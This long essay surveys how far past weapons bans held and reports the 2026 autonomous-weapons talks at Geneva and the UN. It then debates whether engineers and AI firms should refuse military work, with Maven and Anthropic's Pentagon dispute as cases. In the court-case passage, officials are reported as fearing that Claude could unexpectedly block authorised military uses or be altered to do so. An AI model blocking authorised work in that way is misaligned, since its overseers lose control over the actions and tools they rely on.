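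A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Each target could have received more attention than that, because many officers can work at once and planners had prepared some strikes in advance. Still, at that pace a human's approval can become a formality. In 2024, Israeli intelligence officers told *+972 Magazine* that they had sometimes spent about 20 seconds checking a person whom a program called Lavender had marked for attack in Gaza. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify terrorists and said that analysts examined each target independently.

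### Gunpowder and aircraft

*Fortune* summarized Li's point as "War always uses the latest tools," which combines the claims that people try useful technologies in war, that armies keep using them, and that nobody can limit how they do so. Li clearly asserted the first and implied the second. Only the third would make a treaty pointless, and her wish to "control" AI suggests that she doesn't believe it.

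Gunpowder fits the first two claims well. Chinese alchemists discovered it in the ninth century, and an imperial military manual of 1044 contained recipes for it. Europeans had cannon by the 1320s. The best-known exception is Japan. Noel Perrin argued in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) that its rulers turned away from firearms in the seventeenth century after using them on a large scale. Other historians have replied that the shoguns kept their arsenals and that farmers kept guns to scare off animals. Japan was at peace for more than two centuries and needed few weapons of any kind.

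Armies adopted aircraft much faster. The Wright brothers first flew in 1903, and in 1911 an Italian pilot dropped small bombs by hand on Ottoman positions in Libya. At The Hague in 1899, governments had banned dropping explosives from balloons for five years, when balloons were too hard to steer to be much use as bombers. When they renewed the ban in 1907, airships had improved, and France and Germany did not join.

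Even so, governments have limited some uses of gunpowder and aircraft without managing to ban either. In 1868, after Russia had developed a bullet that exploded inside the body, European governments agreed in St Petersburg not to use explosive projectiles lighter than 400 grams. Air forces later fired small explosive shells at other aircraft, which the agreement seemed to forbid, but the rule against using such bullets on people largely survived. Since 1980 a treaty protocol has also forbidden its members to drop incendiary bombs from aircraft on military targets in populated areas.

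### Chemical weapons

Poison gas is the most useful test of the second claim because armies used it on an enormous scale and then mostly stopped. Governments had agreed in 1899 not to fire projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread gas. In April 1915, German troops at Ypres got around this wording by releasing chlorine from cylinders and letting the wind carry it. The other main armies soon used gas too, and by 1918 it had injured more than a million people and killed about 90,000.

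The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war, but countries could still make and store them. Several, including Britain and France, reserved the right to reply in kind, so for them the protocol in effect banned only first use.

Italy broke the ban in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Japan broke it in China. In Europe, the armies of the Second World War held huge stocks of poison gas but did not use them in battle, even when they were losing. The Nazis murdered millions of prisoners with gas, but prisoners could not retaliate as an enemy army might. Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran in the 1980s, and its 1988 chemical attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja killed up to 5,000 people.

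The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 went much further. Its members may not make or own chemical weapons, and international inspectors visit military sites and ordinary chemical factories. The United States destroyed the last of its declared stockpile in 2023. Syria's government still used chemical weapons after joining, and the United States accused Russia in 2024 of using the choking agent chloropicrin in Ukraine, but no army now uses gas on the scale that armies did in 1917.

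Some of this restraint is probably due to the low military value of gas. It depends on the wind, soldiers can wear masks, and an attacker has to advance through the contaminated ground. Fear of retaliation also mattered. Italy and Japan used gas against opponents who could not retaliate with it. Germany had nerve agents that the Allies lacked, but held back partly because its leaders thought the Allies had them too.

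The political scientist Richard Price argued in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) that these explanations are incomplete. People were also horrified by submarines and the bombing of cities, but that horror faded as the weapons became normal. Price thought gas was different partly because governments had condemned it before any army had used it on a large scale. The ban was due partly to luck, since delegates were giving up a weapon that hardly existed. But it gave later critics a rule to appeal to, and countries came to treat obeying it as a mark of civilised conduct.

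Jeffrey Legro offered a rival explanation in *Cooperation under Fire* (1995). He compared gas with submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of cities, which governments had also tried to restrain between the wars. The restraints on submarines and bombing collapsed, and he did not think the rule on gas had been much stronger on paper. He attributed the difference to military culture. Officers who had built their plans around tanks, aircraft or infantry saw gas as a nuisance and didn't prepare to use it.

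Winston Churchill is a difficult example for Price. In July 1944 he asked his military chiefs to study a gas attack on Germany and said it was absurd to consider morality. They advised against the attack for practical reasons. Price's supporters could answer that Churchill had to argue against a rule at all, which he did not have to do each time he sent bombers to a German city. I don't think the episode proves either theory, but it shows that a taboo can restrain a country whose leader doesn't share it.

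### Germs, lasers and atomic bombs

President Richard Nixon ended America's offensive biological weapons programme in 1969. His advisers saw little use for a weapon that takes days to work and could infect the attacker's own troops, and they did not want to teach poorer countries a cheap way to kill on a large scale. Three years later, governments agreed on a convention that bans making and storing biological weapons but has no inspectors.

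The Soviet Union, one of the convention's main members, signed it and then secretly expanded its own biological weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992. But no government has carried out a confirmed large-scale biological attack since 1972, so the limit on use has held much better than the limit on possession.

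Blinding lasers are a rare example of a weapon banned before it was widely used. By the mid-1990s a Chinese company was marketing a portable laser that could damage eyes from kilometres away, and the US Army was developing its own. The Red Cross and Human Rights Watch campaigned against these weapons. In 1995 governments adopted a protocol against lasers designed to blind people permanently, and 111 countries had joined it by May 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

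Armies could accept the ban on blinding lasers because it was narrow and they gave up little. The protocol still allows lasers that measure distance, guide bombs or dazzle someone temporarily, and a soldier who can aim a laser at an enemy's eyes can usually shoot him instead. No army is confirmed to have used a purpose-built blinding laser in battle since 1995.

Nuclear weapons are harder to classify. Nine countries rely on them to deter attack, but nobody has exploded one in war since August 1945. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), Nina Tannenwald used American records to argue that deterrence cannot fully explain why. The United States did not use nuclear weapons against North Vietnam, which had none. American officials worried about how the world would see them, and in 1953 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles complained that a taboo was getting in the way of using the weapons and said that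 officials had to remove it.

Critics think "taboo" is too strong a word. T. V. Paul prefers "tradition", because he thinks leaders held back to protect their reputation and avoid setting a precedent, and a tradition can end when the stakes change. Nuclear weapons also offered little military benefit in Vietnam. Scientists who studied the question for the Pentagon in 1966 found that there were few good targets and that the other side might obtain nuclear weapons and use them on American bases.

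In a 2017 survey experiment, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino described an imaginary war with Iran in which a nuclear strike on a city would spare 20,000 American soldiers. About 60 per cent of the Americans they asked approved of the strike even when it would kill two million civilians. This counts against any theory in which ordinary voters hold the taboo. Tannenwald's evidence was mainly about officials, though, and survey respondents don't have to decide whether to order a real strike.

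### What kind of technology AI is

These cases largely refute the claim that nobody can limit a useful weapon. Limits usually held best where the weapon had little military value or the enemy could retaliate. Moral rules seem to have helped, and inspections helped to remove stockpiles, but neither has often stopped an army that badly wanted to use a weapon and did not expect retaliation.

AI as a whole has more in common with gunpowder and aircraft than with gas, because it has obvious military value and civilians want it for many other purposes. Software is also easier to copy than any of the earlier technologies, so a country can't show that it has deleted every copy of a program the way it can show that it has burned its chemical weapons. A general ban on AI in war would have to cover its use in translation, vehicle repairs and medical scans, and no government at the UN talks was asking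 for one.

Inspection would be difficult even for a narrower ban. Two drones can have the same motors, camera and computer, while only one has software that picks its own targets. The other drone's owner could install that software after the inspectors left. Chemical inspectors face a similar problem because many ingredients of nerve agents have civilian uses, but they can check quantities of listed substances, whereas a drone needs only one copy of the program. Inspectors might be able to monitor the data centres that the largest AI models need, because these are hard to hide, but this wouldn't help with a program small enough to run on a cheap chip.

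Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth reached a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022). They thought a ban on all military AI was unlikely to succeed and rules for particular uses were more likely to. One candidate for such a rule is the control of nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use them, and in 2025 the General Assembly voted 118 to 9 for a resolution on AI in nuclear command systems, according to the United Nations. Every nuclear power has reason to fear an accidental launch, including one of its own, so keeping humans in control serves its interests even without inspectors.

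Autonomous weapons that target people are a less favourable case. As with blinding lasers, armies don't yet depend on them, so they would give up less under a ban now than in ten years. Edwards (2026) reports in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to prohibit these weapons, along with systems that people cannot adequately understand, predict or control. But jamming gives armies a strong reason to want weapons that work without a radio link, and they had no comparable reason to want blinding lasers. Biological weapons may be the closest precedent for enforcement, since governments could agree on a rule, obey it in public and secretly prepare to break it.

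A ban on targeting people would still allow much of today's military AI. An army could use an autonomous system to shoot down missiles or attack radar stations, and could use AI to find targets for officers to approve.

### The September text

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement to which members add protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

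In 2023 the members asked a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements" of a possible instrument, without prejudging what kind it would be, such as a binding treaty or a voluntary declaration (UNODA, 2025). The group agreed on a text in early September 2026, which AFP described as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty (Geo News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026).

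The text defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and attack a target without intervention by its operator. According to 日本時事新聞, the definition leaves out cases in which the person who plans or carries out the attack decides on the specific target and timing. This seems to exclude both main examples from current wars, because a Ukrainian pilot who marks a truck and an American officer who approves a strike that software proposed have each chosen the target and the moment.

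According to the *Post*'s account in InternetUA, American and Russian diplomats spent about 15 hours at the end of the talks changing an earlier draft, in a session closed to cameras and campaigners. They removed a requirement that humans check AI-identified targets before a strike, which would have applied to systems like the one in Iran. They also removed requirements that weapons work predictably and reliably and that users take ethics into account. The two delegations each had about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the edits.

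Under the provisions that remained, countries should still limit the types of target, the area and the duration of an attack, keep the weapons under responsible human command, and be able to switch them off where feasible. They should guard against people trusting a machine's output too readily, and they cannot transfer responsibility to a machine. The International Committee of the Red Cross objected that the group had mostly restated general principles of existing law and had not agreed on any prohibitions.

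### The conference of November 2026

The members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with the text. Two weeks earlier, the United States had submitted a paper in favour of a non-binding document. The Americans argued that governments could revise such a document more easily as technology changed and apply it without waiting for parliaments to ratify it. They also argued that good use of autonomy could reduce the danger to civilians. They wanted a first version by the end of 2029.

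Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a binding protocol and proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 alone. In October, a group of 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy but not Britain, had called for a mandate to negotiate, according to a report in *The Guardian* relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

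Estimates of total support vary with what people were counting. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots told *Newsweek* before the conference that 130 countries favoured a binding instrument, a figure that includes countries outside the convention. Halfway through the week, the group put the number at 98 in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Reuters counted about 100 and named the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents, in a story The Jerusalem Post ran as *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*.

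Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that Russia blocked the conference's opening session in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak. The members never adopted an agenda and spent the week in informal talks.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed over the last night. On Friday afternoon the proposal was to negotiate a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain. This became a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the proposal on the screen was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three the members had agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument,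 with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions.

Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the Associated Press and Rauf described the same result. He blames both Russia and the United States in his headline, but in his account of the final hours, mainly Russia refuses. The United States had argued for a weaker result but did not have to insist on it itself.

The experts will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027, and report in 2028. They are to recommend whether members should adopt the instrument as a binding protocol. This mandate goes slightly further than the 2023 one because the group must write the document, not only list what might go into it. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half empty. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and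 immediate negotiation mandate". The experts also work by consensus, so Russia or the United States can block a recommendation for a binding protocol in 2028 too.

### Votes in New York

The General Assembly decides by majority, so its votes are a better guide to what most governments want, though its resolutions aren't binding. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The counts below come from CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*, Human Rights Watch (2024), Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* and 日本時事新聞.

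| First Committee vote | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 |

The vote totals have barely changed, although the resolutions have become more demanding. The first mainly asked the secretary-general to collect opinions, while the latest called on the convention's members to move to negotiations. The full Assembly adopted the 2025 text by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

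The opponents have changed more. The United States voted for the 2023 resolution but joined Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus in voting against the 2026 one. China abstained in both years. India opposed the 2023 resolution and abstained when the full Assembly voted in 2024. Many of the countries most likely to build advanced autonomous weapons therefore will not support a binding rule, and 163 votes in favor matter less than they appear to if those countries stay out.

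American policy is also unsettled. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires human judgement and compliance with the laws of war in the use of autonomous weapons. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a new version within 90 days, but the government had not published one by late September, InternetUA reported.

### A treaty without the great powers

Countries that want binding rules could negotiate them elsewhere, where no single government has a veto. After talks on landmines and cluster bombs stalled under the same convention, willing governments wrote separate treaties in 1997 and 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither. The landmine treaty still led most countries to stop making and trading the mines, and made even some that stayed out more reluctant to use them.

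Rauf told Deen that supporters may try this route with autonomous weapons if the experts make no progress by 2028. Løvold thinks they have no other choice. But the landmine treaty has become a less encouraging model. Since 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left it, saying they might need mines to stop a Russian invasion. Four of the five, along with Ukraine, abstained in the Assembly's 2024 vote on autonomous weapons.

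## Whether technologists should refuse military work

A treaty on autonomous weapons would leave most military AI legal, so engineers and companies would still have to decide whether to build it. Isaacson asked Li whether the danger was military use of AI or technologists who withdraw from military work, and she declined to choose. Palmer Luckey and Alex Karp, whom Podnews listed as guests on the same series, have argued for years that withdrawal is the danger.

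### The arguments for taking part

Luckey founded the virtual-reality company Oculus and later co-founded Anduril. In August 2018, two months after Google decided to let its Maven contract lapse, he and his colleague Trae Stephens published an article in *The Washington Post* headlined "Silicon Valley should stop ostracizing the military". They argued that the world is safer when the United States leads in technologies such as AI, so engineers who refuse Pentagon work for the sake of peace may make war more likely.

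Luckey has since defended autonomous weapons themselves. On the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in 2025, he said the alternative to smart weapons was dumb weapons, not no weapons. A landmine kills whoever steps on it, while a weapon with good image recognition might distinguish a school bus from a tank. That is an advantage if the smart weapon replaces the landmine. The advantage is smaller if an army uses both, or if it launches attacks it would not otherwise have made because autonomous weapons are cheap.

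Karp has defended military work as something a country owes its soldiers. In his letter to investors when Palantir went public in 2020, he wrote that if people put themselves in harm's way, "we have a duty to give them what they need to do their job". In a 2019 article for the *Post*, "I'm a tech CEO, and I don't think tech CEOs should be making policy", he also argued that elected governments, rather than engineers, should decide how a country uses technology in war.

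A company that declines a contract doesn't make policy in quite that sense, because the government can still buy from someone else. Palantir also told investors in 2020 that it would not work with the Chinese Communist Party, so Karp accepts that a company may turn down a customer on principle. He could reply that American voters, unlike Chinese citizens, can remove their government. That is a reason to trust the Pentagon more than the Chinese army, but it doesn't oblige anyone to accept every contract the Pentagon offers.

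Google's co-founder Sergey Brin made a different argument to employees in 2018, according to *The New York Times*: peace would be safer if the world's militaries were tied to international companies like Google than if they relied only on national defence contractors. A company with staff and customers in many countries loses a great deal when those countries fight. But Google was working for only one country's military, and a company can restrain an army only if it has some say over what the army does. Google's 2026 agreement gives it no veto.

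### From "it will happen" to "we should help"

In a 2023 essay for the *Times*, Karp wrote that America's adversaries "will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates" about military technology, and concluded that American engineers should build it. Li made a similar but less blunt prediction to Isaacson, without drawing that conclusion.

The forecast that military AI is inevitable doesn't by itself justify working on it, just as a doctor's forecast that cyclists will keep doping doesn't justify supplying the drugs. Nurses give clean needles to people they expect to keep injecting drugs, and many people think this is right because it makes the drug use less harmful. An engineer who defends military work by saying that military AI is inevitable needs a similar reason, such as that her work will spare civilians or help a country resist an invasion. She also has to believe that taking part is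 not wrong in itself.

If military AI is inevitable, the case for helping to build it can also be weaker. If the Pentagon will get good AI whoever builds it, it doesn't need any particular engineer, and her refusal does the country little harm. Luckey and Karp think refusal is dangerous, but that is true only if refusal affects the AI the Pentagon gets.

They can avoid the contradiction by distinguishing one person's refusal from a whole industry's. The Pentagon would hardly notice if one engineer refused, but it might fall behind China if they all did. This is a good reason for a country to want some of its engineers to do military work, but it doesn't show that Li, or anyone else in particular, has to.

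### The arguments for refusing

In 2018, Google employees began their protest letter to Sundar Pichai by writing that "Google should not be in the business of war". They also wrote, "We cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties", meaning that Google could not supply the software and leave the Pentagon to answer for the results.

Much of the letter was about Google. Billions of people trusted the company with their emails and locations, and the signers thought Maven would damage that trust and make it harder for Google to recruit. They expected managers to point out that Amazon and Microsoft also did military work, and replied that this made the contract no less risky for Google. Someone could accept these arguments and still be happy for a defence contractor to build the same software.

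Meredith Whittaker, a Google researcher who helped organise the protest and later became president of the messaging service Signal, argued more broadly that no clear line separates analysing images from choosing targets. If an analyst's report on labelled footage can lead to a strike, the company that supplies the labels contributes to the strike.

Maven's later history gives her argument some support. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, told CBS in October 2026 that AI was not picking targets and that targeting was a process. He added that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day had once taken 50 people two weeks, and that one person could now do it with AI in four hours (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). That is about 14 seconds per strike. Other people may check the plan, and Sankar was praising his own product. But if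 his figures are roughly right, software can greatly reduce the human thought behind each strike without choosing any targets.

Some military software is clearly used for targeting and some, such as software that schedules lorry repairs, clearly is not, even if nobody can say exactly where targeting begins. Whittaker's argument is therefore strong against a company that promises its product only labels images, but weaker against military work in general.

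### The replaceability argument

People who refuse military work often hear that someone else will do it. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. If I refuse this work, someone else will soon do it about as well.
2. My refusal will therefore make almost no difference to what the army can do.
3. If a refusal makes almost no difference, I have no moral reason to refuse.

A stronger version adds that the replacement may be less careful, in which case refusing does harm.

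The philosopher Bernard Williams attacked the last step in 1973 with the story of George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons. A laboratory that develops them offers him a job. His family needs the money, and if he turns it down, the job will go to a chemist who will pursue the research more zealously. Judged by consequences alone, George should accept. Williams thought this ignored that George would be working against one of his deepest commitments, and that he has a special responsibility for what he himself does. On this view, an engineer who helps to build an unjust weapon is complicit even if somebody else would have built it.

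The philosopher Jonathan Glover described another problem in 1975. He imagined 100 bandits who each steal a different villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week, each bandit takes just one bean from every plate. No bandit now makes a noticeable difference to any villager, but the villagers go just as hungry. Similarly, thousands of engineers may each slightly improve a large AI model. If an army misuses the model, each engineer can truthfully claim to have contributed almost nothing.

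Other critics accept that only results matter but doubt that a replacement will come soon or do equally good work. Even a short delay can matter in a war. If few people have the necessary skills, the army may have to settle for a worse product or do without. A refusal can also encourage others to refuse, or lead governments and companies to write rules.

The effect of refusing depends on the replacement, as an example with invented numbers shows. An army wants a program that proposes targets and will use it until a better one arrives in 36 months. If a careful company builds it, the program is ready at once and contributes to two wrongful strikes a month, or 72 in all. If that company refuses, the army may find a less careful supplier, whose version contributes to three a month. With a 95 per cent chance that this version is ready after two months, its expected use is 0.95 × 34 = 32.3 months,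 which means about 97 wrongful strikes.

| The company's choice | Chance of a replacement | Delay | Expected months of use | Expected wrongful strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builds it | – | None | 36 | 72 |
| Refuses | 95% | 2 months | 32.3 | 97 |
| Refuses | 95% | 12 months | 22.8 | 68 |
| Refuses | 60% | 2 months | 20.4 | 61 |
| Refuses | 60% | 12 months | 14.4 | 43 |

Refusing leads to more wrongful strikes when a careless replacement is almost certain to come quickly, and to fewer in the other cases. If the replacement were as careful as the original company, refusing would reduce wrongful strikes in every row, though only from 72 to about 65 where the replacement comes quickest.

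The table counts only the program's mistakes. If the program also helps the army stop missile attacks on a city, more people die in each month without it, and someone who thinks it saves more people than it kills will want the delay to be as short as possible. The arithmetic shows how much a refusal changes, but people still have to judge whether the change is good.

The same kind of calculation shows why influence on others can matter more than delay. If three other companies could do the work, and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one agrees is over 99 per cent. That falls to about 66 per cent if a public refusal makes military work so unpopular that each company's chance drops to 30 per cent.

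### Who took over Maven

Google's refusal was close to the case in the top row of the table. In December 2019, nine months after the contract ran out, Business Insider reported that Palantir had taken over the work. It is unclear how long the gap between the two companies was, but it was probably short. Other companies, such as the startup Clarifai, had worked on Maven alongside Google, and Google's early announcement had given the Pentagon time to find a replacement.

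Maven grew far beyond the task Google had taken on. In May 2024 the US Army awarded Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, and a year later the Pentagon raised the limit to almost $1.3 billion. The new limit is more than 80 times the $15 million Google had expected, though the contract covers a longer period and a much broader product. By 2025 the system had more than 20,000 users in the American armed forces, and NATO had bought a version.

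Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied how an Army corps used it. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), she reported that about 20 people could do targeting work comparable to that of more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

Employees who had hoped to keep such software out of the Pentagon therefore failed. It is unclear whether they slowed it down, since nobody knows how fast Maven would have grown with Google's researchers. They had more effect on Google, which kept its pledge against weapons for almost seven years. The work also passed to a company whose chief executive publicly criticised refusals like theirs, so fewer of the people building Maven were likely to object to what it became.

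### Anthropic's conditions

Anthropic tried to do military work with limits. In Amodei (2026), *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, the company's chief executive supported using AI to defend democracies and listed Claude's existing military uses, including intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. He wrote that partly autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine were vital, and that fully autonomous ones might prove vital too. He refused only two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

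He thought mass surveillance was incompatible with democratic values, even where it was legal, because the law had not caught up with what AI could do. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because current models were too unreliable and proper safeguards did not exist, and he offered to help the Pentagon improve the technology. If it became reliable enough and the safeguards existed, Anthropic might drop its condition on autonomous weapons.

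The military had been using Claude since March 2025 under rules that covered both subjects. In September 2025 the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful uses", and Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except those on these two subjects, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), which summarised the company's court filing.

The Pentagon also had practical objections. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a senior official argued that the two categories had large grey areas, and that the military could not negotiate each use with a supplier or risk Claude unexpectedly blocking one. This is a serious problem for any supplier that sets conditions. For example, a ship's crew may let a computer fire at incoming missiles while an officer watches, ready to stop it. People would disagree about whether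 that is a fully autonomous weapon, and somebody has to decide before an attack.

Amodei replied that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation and that military decisions belonged to the military. But a company that keeps a condition eventually has to interpret it. Removing the condition leaves interpretation entirely to the government, which also makes the initial judgment about what is lawful.

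#### The ban and the court cases

Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to accept the Pentagon's terms, and the company refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's products, which put at risk a military contract worth up to $200 million, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with the company. Bloomberg's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) quotes him as saying that American troops would never be "held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech".

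The formal letter that followed was much narrower than Hegseth's announcement. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei wrote that the letter covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, so a contractor could still use Claude for its other customers.

The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and courts have reached different conclusions about the two labels. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and denied it a fair process, according to a CNN report quoted in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label under the other law by two votes to one. Lin's ruling remained in force, but the Pentagon could still keep Claude out of its systems.

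The appeals judges disagreed about whether a supplier that openly sets conditions is a security risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it doing work the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

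Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that it could not access, change or shut down Claude once the military had installed it on classified systems. According to Anthropic, the Pentagon answered that the company could still make changes before each new version. Both claims can be true, and the judges disagree partly about how much a customer should fear a supplier that has announced its limits in advance. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed three major pro-government rulings since 2018.

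#### How quickly the Pentagon replaced Claude

The dispute is also a recent test of the replaceability argument, because Claude was deeply integrated into the military's systems when the ban came. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that in mid-March the Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month just to start moving away from the Anthropic products in use in the Iran war. An order of 6 March had given the military 180 days to remove them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), so the deadline was about 2 September.

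The Pentagon narrowly missed that deadline. On 10 September Emil Michael, its head of research and engineering, told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models and that Maven had switched months earlier. He also said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A month later, Sankar said that the replacement was complete and had no operational impact. He named models from xAI, OpenAI and Google among those in use. Google, which Palantir had replaced on Maven, was therefore helping to replace Anthropic, another company that had refused.

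Michael and Sankar both had reasons to say the change went well. Even so, there is little sign that the refusal harmed the Pentagon much. Anthropic had tried to prevent such harm by offering to supply Claude at nominal cost, with support from its engineers, until a replacement was ready. Its refusal makes more sense as an attempt to avoid complicity in two particular uses, and perhaps to persuade other companies to set similar limits, than as an attempt to weaken the military.

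Refusal has had mixed results as a way to persuade others. OpenAI publicly supported Anthropic's two limits, then signed its own deal with the Pentagon. Nolan reported that some employees objected, customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior person resigned. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. Anthropic's refusal probably contributed to this, because it gave critics something to compare OpenAI's terms with.

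But the next company to refuse will have less bargaining power. Michael said that relying on one model had been a mistake and that he wanted several in future. *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reports that by April, generals were calling small defence AI startups they had previously overlooked. A buyer with many suppliers can replace any of them more quickly, which moves the next refusal towards the top of the table.

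### What AI professionals thought in 2019

Protest letters show what the most motivated employees think. Surveys are better evidence of what other employees think, but the two most useful ones date from autumn 2019, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the release of ChatGPT.

CSET asked 160 AI professionals in the United States how they felt about working on Pentagon-funded AI projects. Catherine Aiken, Rebecca Kagan and Michael Page published the results in 2020 as *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* About three-quarters of respondents were positive or neutral, and about a quarter were negative. With only 160 people, these percentages could easily be off by about eight points, even if the sample was representative. Respondents were more willing to work on projects with humanitarian uses, and discomfort with how the Pentagon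 might use their work was a leading reason to refuse.

Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that 58 per cent strongly opposed researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 20 per cent for military surveillance and 6 per cent for logistics. Fewer than one in five of the people contacted replied, and those with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply.

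The results can be reconciled because the surveys asked different questions. CSET asked people whether they would be willing to take Pentagon money themselves, while Zhang's team asked whether they approved of particular kinds of work, whoever did it. "AI projects" could mean almost anything, and people who pictured logistics software had less to object to than people who were asked about killing. Neither survey supports the idea that AI researchers as a group rejected military work in 2019, even a year after the Maven protest. Most of the strong opposition was to autonomous weapons, which are also the subject of one of Anthropic's limits.

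### Where Li's answer fits

Li's remarks to Isaacson are compatible with several of these positions. She said that people sometimes need AI to defend peace, which conflicts with the view that nobody should do military work. She could still refuse to do it herself, just as someone can think a country needs prison guards without being willing to become one.

Li's wish to control AI so that it doesn't hurt people unnecessarily sounds a little like Anthropic's position. But a Pentagon official who wants officers to control AI, without conditions from the supplier, could use the same words. Gioino reports no comment from Li on Anthropic's dispute.

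Li also didn't use the replaceability argument. Her 2018 statement resembles George's objection to the laboratory, which doesn't depend on whether someone else would take the job.
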